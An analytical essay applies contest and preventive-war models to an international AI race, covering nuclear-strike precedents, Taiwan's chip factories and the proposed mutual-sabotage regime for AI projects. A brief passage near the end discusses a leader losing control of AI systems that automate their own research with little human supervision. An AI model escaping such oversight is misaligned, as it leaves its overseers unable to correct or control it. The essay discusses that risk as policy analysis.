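A poor country may fight harder than a rich one even if both want the same thing. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argued that this is why poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones. The weaker side gains more from fighting than from producing, so it devotes a larger share of its resources to fighting.

In his model, two sides with resources R₁ and R₂ divide them between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and the ratio of their fighting efforts, F₁ and F₂, determines how they share it. The equations, which Heley (2022) restates in an online implementation also titled *The Paradox of Power*, allow for the gains that two economies make by trading with each other. Leaving those gains out, the pool is

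I = R₁ + R₂ − F₁ − F₂,

and the shares are

s₁ = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ) and s₂ = 1 − s₁.

When the richer side moves one unit from production to fighting, it increases its share by m × s₁s₂/F₁. The pool shrinks by one unit, of which it would have received s₁. It stops when the gain and the loss are equal, and the poorer side does the same, so

F₁ = m × s₂ × I and F₂ = m × s₁ × I.

According to these conditions, the side with the smaller share fights harder. But in this contest the side that fights harder gets the larger share. Both can be true only if the two efforts are equal, in which case each side gets half the pool. Substituting F₁ = F₂ into the equation for the pool gives

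F₁ = F₂ = m(R₁ + R₂) / (2(1 + m)).

The poorer side can match its rival only if it has that much to spend. Setting the effort to be no greater than R₂ and rearranging gives the condition

R₁/R₂ ≤ (m + 2)/m.

The two sides end with equal incomes if the stronger side has no more than 3 times the weaker side's resources when m is 1, or no more than 1.5 times when m is 4.

For example, if m is 1 and the two sides have 200 and 100 units of resources, each spends 75 on fighting. That is 37.5% of the richer side's resources and 75% of the poorer side's. They split the remaining 150 equally, so each gets 75. The poorer side has caught up, but it could have had 100 if both sides had spent nothing on fighting and kept their own output.

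Past the limit, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and still falls behind. The decisiveness of conflict, m, determines whether fighting narrows or widens the gap between rich and poor. If the richer side has resources of 500 and the poorer side 100, with m at 1, their final incomes are about 210 and 145, a ratio of less than 1.5 to 1. With m at 4, the ratio is about 7 to 1, wider than the 5 to 1 they started with.

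Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people and found support for the paradox of power. The subjects played for small sums, so the results are better evidence about the incentives in the model than about governments. Cruz and Torrens (2019), in *The paradox of power revisited*, modeled groups that fight each other while their members fight over the spoils. In their model the paradox holds within a group but not between groups, so it may not apply to rival states.

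In Hirshleifer's model, an AI advantage can also make the weaker side fight harder. If both sides have 150 units, m is 1, and each unit of the leader's fighting effort counts nine times as much as the weaker side's, the leader spends 37.5 units on fighting and the weaker side spends 112.5, three-quarters of everything it has. In the simple ratio contest, the same advantage cut the weaker side's effort from 25% of the prize to 9%.

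The models differ in what the weaker side gives up when it fights. In the simple contest, it gives up the full value of whatever it puts into fighting. In Hirshleifer's model, the leader takes three-quarters of what both sides produce, so the weaker side loses only a quarter of the output it forgoes to fight and has little reason to keep producing. A country that expected an AI leader to capture most of its future income might therefore devote its economy to resistance. A country that could keep its own output and stood to lose only some disputed territory or influence would have more reason to concede.

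### Which form fits an AI advantage

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived each form from general properties, or axioms. In both forms, the odds between two sides do not depend on the strength of anyone who is not fighting. The ratio form also requires that the odds stay the same if both sides multiply their forces by the same number, while the difference form requires that they stay the same if both sides add the same amount.

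Suppose the leader has two units of some military input and its rival has one, and both then increase that input tenfold. With m at 1, the ratio form gives the leader a two-in-three chance of winning both before and after the increase. With k at 1, the difference form gives it a 73% chance before and near-certainty after. This suggests choosing between the forms by asking whether the leader's unchanged ratio or its much larger absolute surplus would matter more if both countries multiplied their AI systems tenfold.

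How hard the weaker side resists, and whether it resists at all, may depend on the kind of conflict. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, survey ways to derive the formulas for each side's chance of winning from assumptions about luck. The ratio form results if luck multiplies a side's military capacity, and the logistic form if luck adds to or subtracts from it. They also describe an interpretation in which effort produces a number of independent attempts and the side with the best single attempt wins. If one side makes 90 attempts and the other makes 10 of the same quality, the second side has the best one 10% of the time, which matches the ratio form. A search for weaknesses in computer networks might work like this, in which case a country with far fewer AI systems would always have some reason to keep searching.

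Battles between armies may be different. Hirshleifer notes that an army gains enormously by going from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger, so extra effort should become more valuable as the forces approach equality and less valuable after that. The difference form has this property, unlike the ratio form. As partial support, he cites Trevor Dupuy's study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which the turning point was close to equality. Dupuy attributed the small departure from equality to the German army's greater effectiveness per unit.

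*Clausewitz on Auctions* (Häfner, 2012) models a war as a tug-of-war made up of many battles and derives a ratio form for the war as a whole. A formula that fits single battles may therefore be wrong for the war.

The evidence from real conflicts is thin, and Jia and Skaperdas found little work estimating these functions. One of the two main sources for that work is a dataset of major battles from 1600 to 1989, in which military historians coded each side's numbers, weapons, morale and leadership. Most of these battles lasted no more than a day. Economists have fitted both forms to battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War without settling which is better. Even a good fit would not tell us much about a contest in which one side's AI had changed how forces are used.

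Hirshleifer recommended the ratio form for something like an ideal battlefield, with no hiding places, full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. He thought the difference form suited wars with refuges, poor information and a victor who becomes tired or distracted. A leader in AI whose systems never tired and could find every hidden asset would bring the contest closer to the ratio form, in which a side that gives up loses everything and so always makes some effort. Submission would then be less attractive to the weaker side, even though resistance would be hopeless.

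A leader that wanted submission might therefore do better to leave its rival something worth keeping. In the example with stakes of 10 and 3, the weaker side kept 11% because of the shape of the curve rather than the leader's generosity. A leader with near-perfect surveillance would have to leave that share on purpose, and its rival would have to believe that the leader would keep doing so.

### What contest models leave out

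Neither side negotiates in these models. Ewerhart assumes that talks are impossible or have already failed. Contest and bargaining models can be combined, because each side's prospects in a fight determine what it can demand in a settlement. Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that peaceful settlements between potential enemies depend partly on what each spends on arms. A weaker side might therefore build weapons to get a better settlement, without ever expecting to use them.

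Such spending can undermine the settlement it is meant to improve. Chang and Luo (2017), in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, find conditions under which both sides choose to fight, even though bargaining would avoid the destruction, because arming to protect a settlement is expensive. Uncertainty about relative strength also makes settlement harder. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) models a government that offers its opponent a transfer when neither can be sure how a fight would go, and examines when a transfer can be large enough to guarantee peace.

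The simple contests also assume that fighting leaves the prize intact. In the difference form, stakes of 10 and 6 led to war. But if any resistance would destroy a third of the prize, the weaker side would be fighting for something worth only 4 to it, and no amount of effort would be worthwhile. It would submit, because giving up would leave it an 11% chance of the whole prize. As in the bargaining model, this would not sway a government that expected to lose everything by submitting.

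More than two countries may also be involved. For the difference form, Ewerhart and Sun find in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that at most one contestant makes any effort when luck matters at least moderately. If that held for AI, the other states might all leave resistance to someone else, or submit together. But each contestant in the model fights for itself, so the result does not cover an alliance that pools its members' efforts against the leader.

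The largest omission in these models is timing. Both sides choose their efforts once, simultaneously, with the leader's advantage already fixed, so the weaker side cannot act earlier. A weaker side that would make no effort against a ninety-ninefold advantage might fight hard while the advantage was still twofold, if it knew how large the lead would become.

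## When does a state attack before its rival's lead becomes decisive?

A government that expects a rival to pull far ahead may prefer to fight while it still has a reasonable chance. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941 with a smaller navy and a far smaller economy. Its naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's strength that year to about 30% by 1944, so a war that looked risky in 1941 would have looked hopeless by then. Force used for this reason is called preventive, and it can make sense even when both sides know that a settlement would harm them less than a war.

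### Why the leader cannot buy off an attack

Suppose the two sides divide a stake worth 1 every year instead of once, and value each year's benefits at 0.9 times the previous year's. The whole stream is then worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

A war settles the dispute for good, so the winner gets all 10. This year the weaker side has an even chance of winning. Next year the leader's AI systems will mature, and the chance will fall to 0.05. If war costs the weaker side b, then fighting is worth

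0.5 × 10 − b = 5 − b this year, and

0.05 × 10 − b = 0.5 − b next year.

If b, the harm war would do to the weaker side, is more than 0.5, fighting next year would be worse for that side than surrender. The leader will then demand everything and get it. To prevent an attack now, the leader has to offer at least 5 − b this year, but this year's stake is worth only 1, so the weaker side attacks unless b is more than 4, or 40% of everything in dispute. If b is below 0.5, the weaker side could keep a little next year, but far too little to prevent the attack.

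A promise of half the stake forever would be worth 5 to the weaker side, if the weaker side could rely on it, and would spare both sides a war. But even if the leader sincerely wanted to make that promise, nothing would stop it from taking everything back next year. Fearon explained preventive war in 1995 as this kind of commitment problem, which can arise even if the leader isn't hostile today.

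Powell's 2006 article, *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalised the argument. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far in one period that no concession available in that period can make up for it. The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as its size. If the weaker side's chance of winning a war fell from 0.5 to 0.05 over nine years, by 0.05 a year, it could still threaten to fight next year with a 0.45 chance of winning. Even if war did the weaker side no damage, the leader could keep the peace by giving it 0.95 of the first year's stake, 0.9 of the second year's, and less each year after that. The weaker side would end up just as weak as after a sudden shift, but it would never gain by attacking. In this example, the leader can always offer enough to prevent war if the chance falls by no more than about 0.055 a year.

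An AI lead that took a decade to produce new weapons and a larger economy would be less likely to provoke an attack than one that did so in a year. If both sides knew when a sudden jump in the stronger side's power would come, the weaker side would wait until just before it to attack, because until then it could still threaten war. But nobody knows when an AI lead would become decisive, so a government waiting for the last safe moment might miss it.

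Nuclear retaliation could easily push the losses from war above 4 on this scale, and the weaker side would then give way. But this depends on what it expects to happen after giving way. In Goldstein's version of the bargaining model, where the loser has nothing further to lose, the weaker side would attack unless war destroyed more than about 78% of the stake.

### When the threat of an attack is enough

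In these models, the shift in power happens without any government choosing it, as population growth does. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) points out that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in military power. A government that expects its investment to provoke an attack may decide not to invest. Whether it invests depends on how large the shift would be, what a war would cost, and whether the other side can see the investment.

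In a simplified version of their model, an observer loses S if a rival's project succeeds and loses c if it attacks the project. If c is larger than S, the observer tolerates the project and the shift happens peacefully. American officials reasoned this way about China's first atomic bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes how the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and sounded out Moscow about joint action. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. China tested its bomb that October.

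If S is larger than c and the observer can see the project, the threat to attack is credible, so the rival does not invest and there is no war. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed regime in which states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, relies on this result.

Mistaken wars become possible if S is larger than c but the project is hidden. The rival may hope to finish before anyone notices, and the observer has to act on suspicion. If it puts the chance of a secret project at q, attacking is worthwhile when

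q × S > c.

With S at 4 and c at 1, the observer attacks once it thinks a secret project is more than 25% likely. If its estimates are accurate, nearly three out of four attacks made just above that threshold will hit a country that has no such project. If c is only 0.4, the threshold falls to 10%. Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to launch it against countries that are not arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was partly about a nuclear weapons programme that Iraq no longer had. AI that lowered c for precise attacks could therefore lead to more wars of this kind.

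An AI project is only partly visible, because satellites can find a large data centre and its power stations but cannot detect a better training method. An AI project is also harder to abandon than a bomb project. Companies do most of the investing, for profit, so a government that gave up advanced AI would lose much of its expected economic growth as well as a possible weapon. If the threat of war does not persuade the government to accept that loss, power will shift anyway, as in Fearon's model.

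### Why the leader might attack first

Preventive war tempts whichever side is losing ground, even if that side is ahead. Suppose the leader would win a war this year with a probability of 0.95, but only 0.5 next year, when its rival catches up. War now is worth 9.5 minus the leader's losses from fighting. If the leader expects the rival to use its new strength as ruthlessly as in the first example, it attacks unless those losses would exceed 8.5. If it expects equality to bring an even split of the stake, peace is worth up to 5.5 to it and the threshold falls to 4. The leader's fears about what an equal rival would do can therefore more than double the losses it will accept in a war.

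Some Americans made this argument about the Soviet Union when only the United States had atomic weapons. A version of it has returned with AI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that performs a wide variety of tasks at a human level. The same report warns that AGI does not automatically bring wealth and power, which would weaken the case for an early attack.

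### What attacks on nuclear programmes have achieved

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for an attack on an AI project. In both cases, a rival is building something that could change the balance of power, and it needs expensive facilities that others can bomb or hack. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines attacks that governments made or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. It finds that governments were more likely to attack a country's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, when the two countries had fought before, when the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. These findings suggest that the decision depends heavily on how threatening the rival seems.

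In eight of the best-documented cases, four programmes came under attack and four did not:

| Programme | What rivals did | Did the country get the bomb? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Allied sabotage and bombing during the Second World War | No |
| Iraq | Iranian air raid in 1980, Israeli air raid in 1981, American-led bombing in 1991 | No |
| Syria | Israeli air raid in 2007 | No |
| Iran | Iraqi air raids in the 1980s, Stuxnet, Israeli and American strikes in 2025 and 2026 | Not as far as anyone knows |
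| Soviet Union | Some Americans urged an attack in the 1940s and 1950s | Yes, 1949 |
| China | The United States considered an attack in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union in 1969 | Yes, 1964 |
| Pakistan | India considered an attack in the 1980s | Yes, first test in 1998 |
| North Korea | The United States prepared for an attack in 1994 | Yes, first test in 2006 |

The attackers chose their targets, so these cases are weak evidence that bombing works in general. None of the four attacked countries had nuclear weapons, and most of the attacks on them before 2025 came during a wider war. The Soviet Union, China and North Korea, whose programmes were not attacked, could all have done terrible damage in return even before they had a bomb. Germany and Iraq also lost wars that ended their programmes. Outside an ongoing war, governments have considered attacks more often than they have made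 them.

Supporters of preventive strikes most often cite Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor in June 1981. The raid destroyed the reactor, and Iraq did not rebuild it. But *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that the attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme. The programme had to take a slower, more difficult technical route, and Iraq ran it badly. Even so, a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped the programme.

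A single raid can be enough to stop a rival's project. Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor in Syria in September 2007, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it.

Software sabotage has had more modest results. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built together, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at destructive speeds. David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in 2012 that the worm had temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges running there. American officials estimated internally that it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by eighteen months to two years, though some experts inside and outside the government thought the delay was shorter.

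Diplomacy has sometimes gained more time than this. Instead of bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, the United States negotiated an agreement that froze plutonium production there for eight years. North Korea later pursued uranium enrichment in secret, and the agreement collapsed.

### What Iran has shown since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined before the campaign ended twelve days later. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). President Trump declared the programme "obliterated". The Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated in a leaked early assessment that the attacks had set the programme back by a few months, and the Pentagon later said up to two years.

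Outsiders cannot check either estimate, because Iran has kept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors out of the bombed sites since the strikes. On 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still pressing Iran to let them return, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Before the strikes, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. They can no longer verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran had enriched the uranium to 60%, and a bomb needs about 90%.

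One site shows how much knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme the attackers lost. Iran told the IAEA on 12 June 2025 that it had another enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان*. The bombing began on 13 June, so the visit never took place. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material.

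The strikes did not settle the dispute either. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and Iran's nuclear facilities were attacked again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Trump said the war was meant to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, a danger he had claimed to have removed eight months earlier. The heaviest fighting subsided in April, but talks on new limits to the nuclear programme never began. In November, Iran argued that it did not have to accept full monitoring while under threat of American attack.

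In terms of Debs and Monteiro's model, the attacks turned Iran's largely visible programme into a largely hidden one. The United States and Israel now have to act on suspicion, and Iran has more reason to want a weapon and a better chance of building one unnoticed. An attack on an AI project might have the same effect, because the survivors could move the work into smaller, secret facilities. The attacker would then know less about its rival's progress than before.

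### Why an attack over AI looks unlikely

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, have applied this kind of reasoning to AI. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables on which they think the danger depends. Each has a counterpart in the models above:

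- The character of the expected shift in power. In the worked example, this is how far and how fast the weaker side's chance of winning falls.
- The effectiveness of the possible ways to prevent it. The example assumes that a war settles everything for good, which few attacks on nuclear programmes have done.
- The cost of each of those ways, including any retaliation.
- How inevitable conflict with the rival seems. This covers both war and the excessive demands the rival might make once it is stronger.

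A preventive attack is unlikely because leaders would have to believe four things at once: that AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of an enemy, that this enemy was bent on destroying them, that force could prevent this outcome, and that they could keep the attack from growing into a general war, which might also destroy them. Burdette and Demelash think that leaders who believed all this might "roll the iron dice" and attack. But a leader who seriously doubted any of the four would have good reason to wait.

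They also expect less danger if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because governments will think they have time to catch up. This is the gradual case in Powell's argument, where the leader can keep the peace at every step. The danger rises if AI systems improve themselves so quickly that the military balance changes before rivals can adapt.

An attack may not delay the rival for long enough to be worthwhile. Suppose the weaker side now gets half of the yearly stake, expects to get nothing from next year on, and values each year at 0.9 of the year before. An attack that puts off this loss by two years saves it 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81), or about 0.86 of a year's stake, so the attack is worthwhile only if the losses from fighting are smaller than that. A war that settled the dispute for good could be worth fighting even with losses of almost 4 times the yearly stake. Most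 estimates of the delay from Stuxnet and from the 2025 strikes on Iran were two years or less.

A two-year setback might matter more in AI, however, because it would be more than three times the average American lead over China and so could turn the weaker side into the leader. The attacker would have to keep advancing in the meantime, and its own data centres would be obvious targets for retaliation. Iran has already treated data centres as military targets, bombing Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

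An attacker would also have trouble destroying a rival's model weights and technical knowledge, which matter most. Bombs can wreck the data centres where a company trains its models, but a copy of a trained model's weights fits on a few storage drives, and the company's engineers remember how they built it. Inspectors have lost track of hundreds of kilograms of uranium in Iran, and weights would be far easier to hide. But running a powerful model at scale takes enormous numbers of chips, which are hard to hide. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no small set of targets would be worth attacking.

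Both their working paper and the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One possible reason, based on the calculation above, is that the leader starts with better odds and may have more to lose. The leader would also know from experience what AGI could do, while a state trying to prevent the first AGI would have to go to war based on a forecast of its capabilities.

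Clark concludes from this research that if attacks are likeliest when leaders believe AI will be immensely powerful, telling them how powerful it could become might itself increase the risk of war. He still thinks most people would rather inform policymakers than withhold this information from them.

### Why states might risk war anyway

Rendall and colleagues accept much of this. They doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's AI programme, and they note that the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. A government would struggle to explain to its own public why it had bombed a rival to stop a training run, which looks less threatening than a missile on a launch pad.

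Yet Rendall and colleagues point out that states have gone to war for fear that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is their main evidence that nuclear weapons might not prevent such a war. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

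The Cuban missile crisis is only partly comparable, because Kennedy rejected an immediate air strike and chose a blockade, which left the next move to Moscow. The United States also had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, so the crisis shows only what a stronger state was prepared to risk. Still, it suggests that a war over AI could begin with a blockade, an ultimatum or a limited cyberattack by a government that accepted some chance of escalation and then lost control of events.

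A state might also strike first out of fear for its nuclear forces. If it believed that a rival could soon use AI to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles, it might use force in a crisis while it still could. Rendall and colleagues note that this fear could make governments quick to use force even if the fear had no basis.

### Whether ambiguity is more dangerous than speed

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives. During this period, governments know that something important may be coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are, what they intend or what would provoke them. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty between Washington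 and Moscow led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Kreps expects the problem to be worse with AI, because progress is hard to observe and the leading companies have their own timetables and motives. She concludes that a faster race could be safer if the main players could follow each other's progress through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. She also thinks AGI, once built, could help governments predict how an opponent would interpret a sanction or blockade, which would reduce the misunderstandings that turn crises into wars.

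Debs and Monteiro's model supports part of the case for Kreps's proposal. Hidden investment leads to mistaken wars, while visible investment lets a threat work without being carried out. That benefit comes from visibility, not speed. In Fearon's model, both sides know exactly what is happening, and the weaker side attacks because it can see a large, sudden shift in power coming. A fast and transparent race could produce that situation. Kreps's proposal is safer only if, once rivals had seen how far ahead the leader was, the leader would stop or could offer them an assurance they could rely on.

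Transparency may also be hard to arrange. Kreps acknowledges that a state that discloses its progress could be at a disadvantage if its rival does not. She suggests small, verifiable steps, arguing that even enemies want to avoid a catastrophic miscalculation.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote another paper in the collection, thinks speed itself is the danger, because competition tempts companies and governments to cut corners on safety and the pace of change makes international crises more likely. In their introduction, the editors note his warning that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Kreps and Brundage also expect different timetables. Kreps assumed full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a long and dangerous period of ambiguity. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI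 would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On his timetable, governments would have little time to misread each other, but also little time to adjust to a new balance of power.

### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan may be the most likely place for these pressures to lead to war. Rendall and colleagues point out that Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. In 2019, Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, according to a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. Its main chipmaker, TSMC, has since also begun producing advanced chips in Arizona.

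China could try to slow American AI development by attacking the supply of chips from Taiwan, which would avoid some of the problems of attacking the United States directly. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and Beijing could present a blockade as part of an old dispute over sovereignty. American export controls already deny China many of the best chips made in Taiwan, so a halt in production might hurt American AI developers more than Chinese ones.

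A Chinese attack on Taiwan would not immediately stop American AI projects, because the chips already in their data centres would keep working. China would also lose Taiwanese chips that its other industries need, and fighting could destroy factories it might otherwise hope to control. The greatest risk is that the United States might defend the island, in which case China would be at war with the nuclear-armed rival it had tried to avoid fighting.

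Beijing has reasons to want Taiwan that have nothing to do with AI, so the AI race could tip it toward war if Chinese leaders came to believe that their position would be worse in a few years. American leaders could also fear a decline if they thought that losing access to Taiwan's chip factories would end their lead. Either government might then take risks in a crisis over Taiwan that it would never take over a training run.

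## Can the threat of sabotage stop a rival from building the lead?

A government that wants to avoid a war over AI could threaten to sabotage its rival's project. If the rival believed the threat, it would hold back without being attacked. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) develops this idea. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They expect states to respond to any bid for AI dominance with sabotage, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes *mutual assured destruction* (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

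The proposal predicts that states will sabotage each other's most dangerous projects whether or not anyone plans for it, and it recommends that they make this standoff as stable as they can. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that some responses have confused the prediction with the recommendation.

### What the proposal assumes

MAIM depends on four premises:

- Rivals would see a bid for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a threat to their survival.
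- They could detect the bid in time.
- They could disable the project at a cost they were willing to bear.
- Each side would know all this, so neither would make the attempt.

Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without people. His example is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research, according to *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hendrycks thinks a recursion would probably take months, and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. He and his co-authors want states to leave data centres alone if they only run AI services for consumers.

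A state would escalate in steps, beginning with spying on the rival's project and moving on to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. The last step would be broader hostilities that threatened things unrelated to AI. Abecassis argues that starting with milder measures gives the rival several chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough.

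Hendrycks and his co-authors also propose ways to keep sabotage from turning into a war. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack, build data centres far from cities so that an attack killed fewer people, and gradually open their projects to inspection. They would also avoid fortifying their data centres, since a heavily protected project would look like a bid for dominance. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar restriction in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's retaliation.

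The same strategy aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, so a data centre would have to keep out thieves while remaining open to sabotage by a major power. This could be difficult. Delaney therefore suggests that anyone who favours MAIM should want developers to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity.

### Whether a rival would fear for its survival

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons why superintelligence might not let one country dominate the rest. The leader may never get far ahead, since progress has been fairly steady and China has stayed within months of the United States. A rival could also steal the leader's model, or protect its nuclear forces well enough to still be able to retaliate.

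Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an insurmountable one, because the same lag matters more when progress is faster. A supporter of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggested treating theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the lead that the rival fears.

The trailing government also has to believe in the danger. Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. Chinese spies can probably follow American research closely, but predicting how an unprecedented technology will change the balance of power is much harder. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem less convinced than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. In *Promoting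 Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the RAND Corporation, Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spies and military hackers need little persuading, because preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is already their job. That is a good reason to expect preparations, but it doesn't show that a head of government would approve an attack that could start a war.

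A rival might also fear that the leader would lose control of its own AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think this danger would be especially high during a recursion, when people would supervise very little of the work. They think it would alarm even the leader's allies. The leader could not remove this fear by promising to use its AI peacefully, since the fear doesn't depend on the leader's intentions.

### Whether a rival could see the bid coming

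The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would struggle to follow each other's progress. They can track chips and data centres, but new algorithms and model designs may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials said they were surprised.

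Intelligence agencies would also have to watch many laboratories. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States that develop frontier models, and he thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate. Either country could spread false information to make its AI look less advanced. A spy who monitors a rival's progress can also steal its methods, so monitoring could raise tensions.

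Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, the United States might mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence and attack. If American agencies missed an important new model design, they might do nothing until it was too late. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack and so tries to attack first.

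Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but they say the race creates that danger with or without MAIM. This answers the charge that their proposal is to blame, but the proposal could still fail, because nobody can sabotage a recursion without knowing it is under way.

Even a government with excellent intelligence might not know when to act. AI systems take over research gradually, so a developer can approach full automation through steps that each look too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call *salami slicing*. Abecassis also doubts that governments could draw the line earlier. A model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers also cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model considerably after training it.

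Hendrycks and Khoja argue that precise limits are unnecessary. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russia, which shows some restraint when flying near NATO countries even though nobody has said exactly what would get an aircraft shot down. But the gradual automation of research may never produce an event that both governments can recognise at once, as they can a blackout or a jet crossing a border.

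Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept them. Abecassis finds this circular because a government cannot credibly threaten a project it cannot see, so it would need the inspections before it could make the threat. The government could instead threaten ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but he compares this to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage and add inspections later. That is plausible as long as security at most leading laboratories is as lax as they say.

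The two sides also disagree about how much time a rival would have to respond. Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that a recursion would move too fast for any response, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. Suppose a recursion makes the leader's research ten times as fast and its rival takes two months to notice. In those two months, the leader makes as much progress as it would in 20 months at today's pace, while the rival makes two months' worth. The lead therefore grows by 18 months before the rival has decided how to respond.

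MAIM faces a different problem if AI improves too slowly. Delaney points out that the leader may then never gain a decisive advantage, and its rivals would have no reason to attack. The scheme therefore works best when the leader moves fast enough to frighten its rivals but slowly enough for them to respond.

### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI development is an easy target. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings so large and hot that companies cannot easily put them underground. The best chips come through fragile supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. A developer could reduce these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that it needs to stay competitive.

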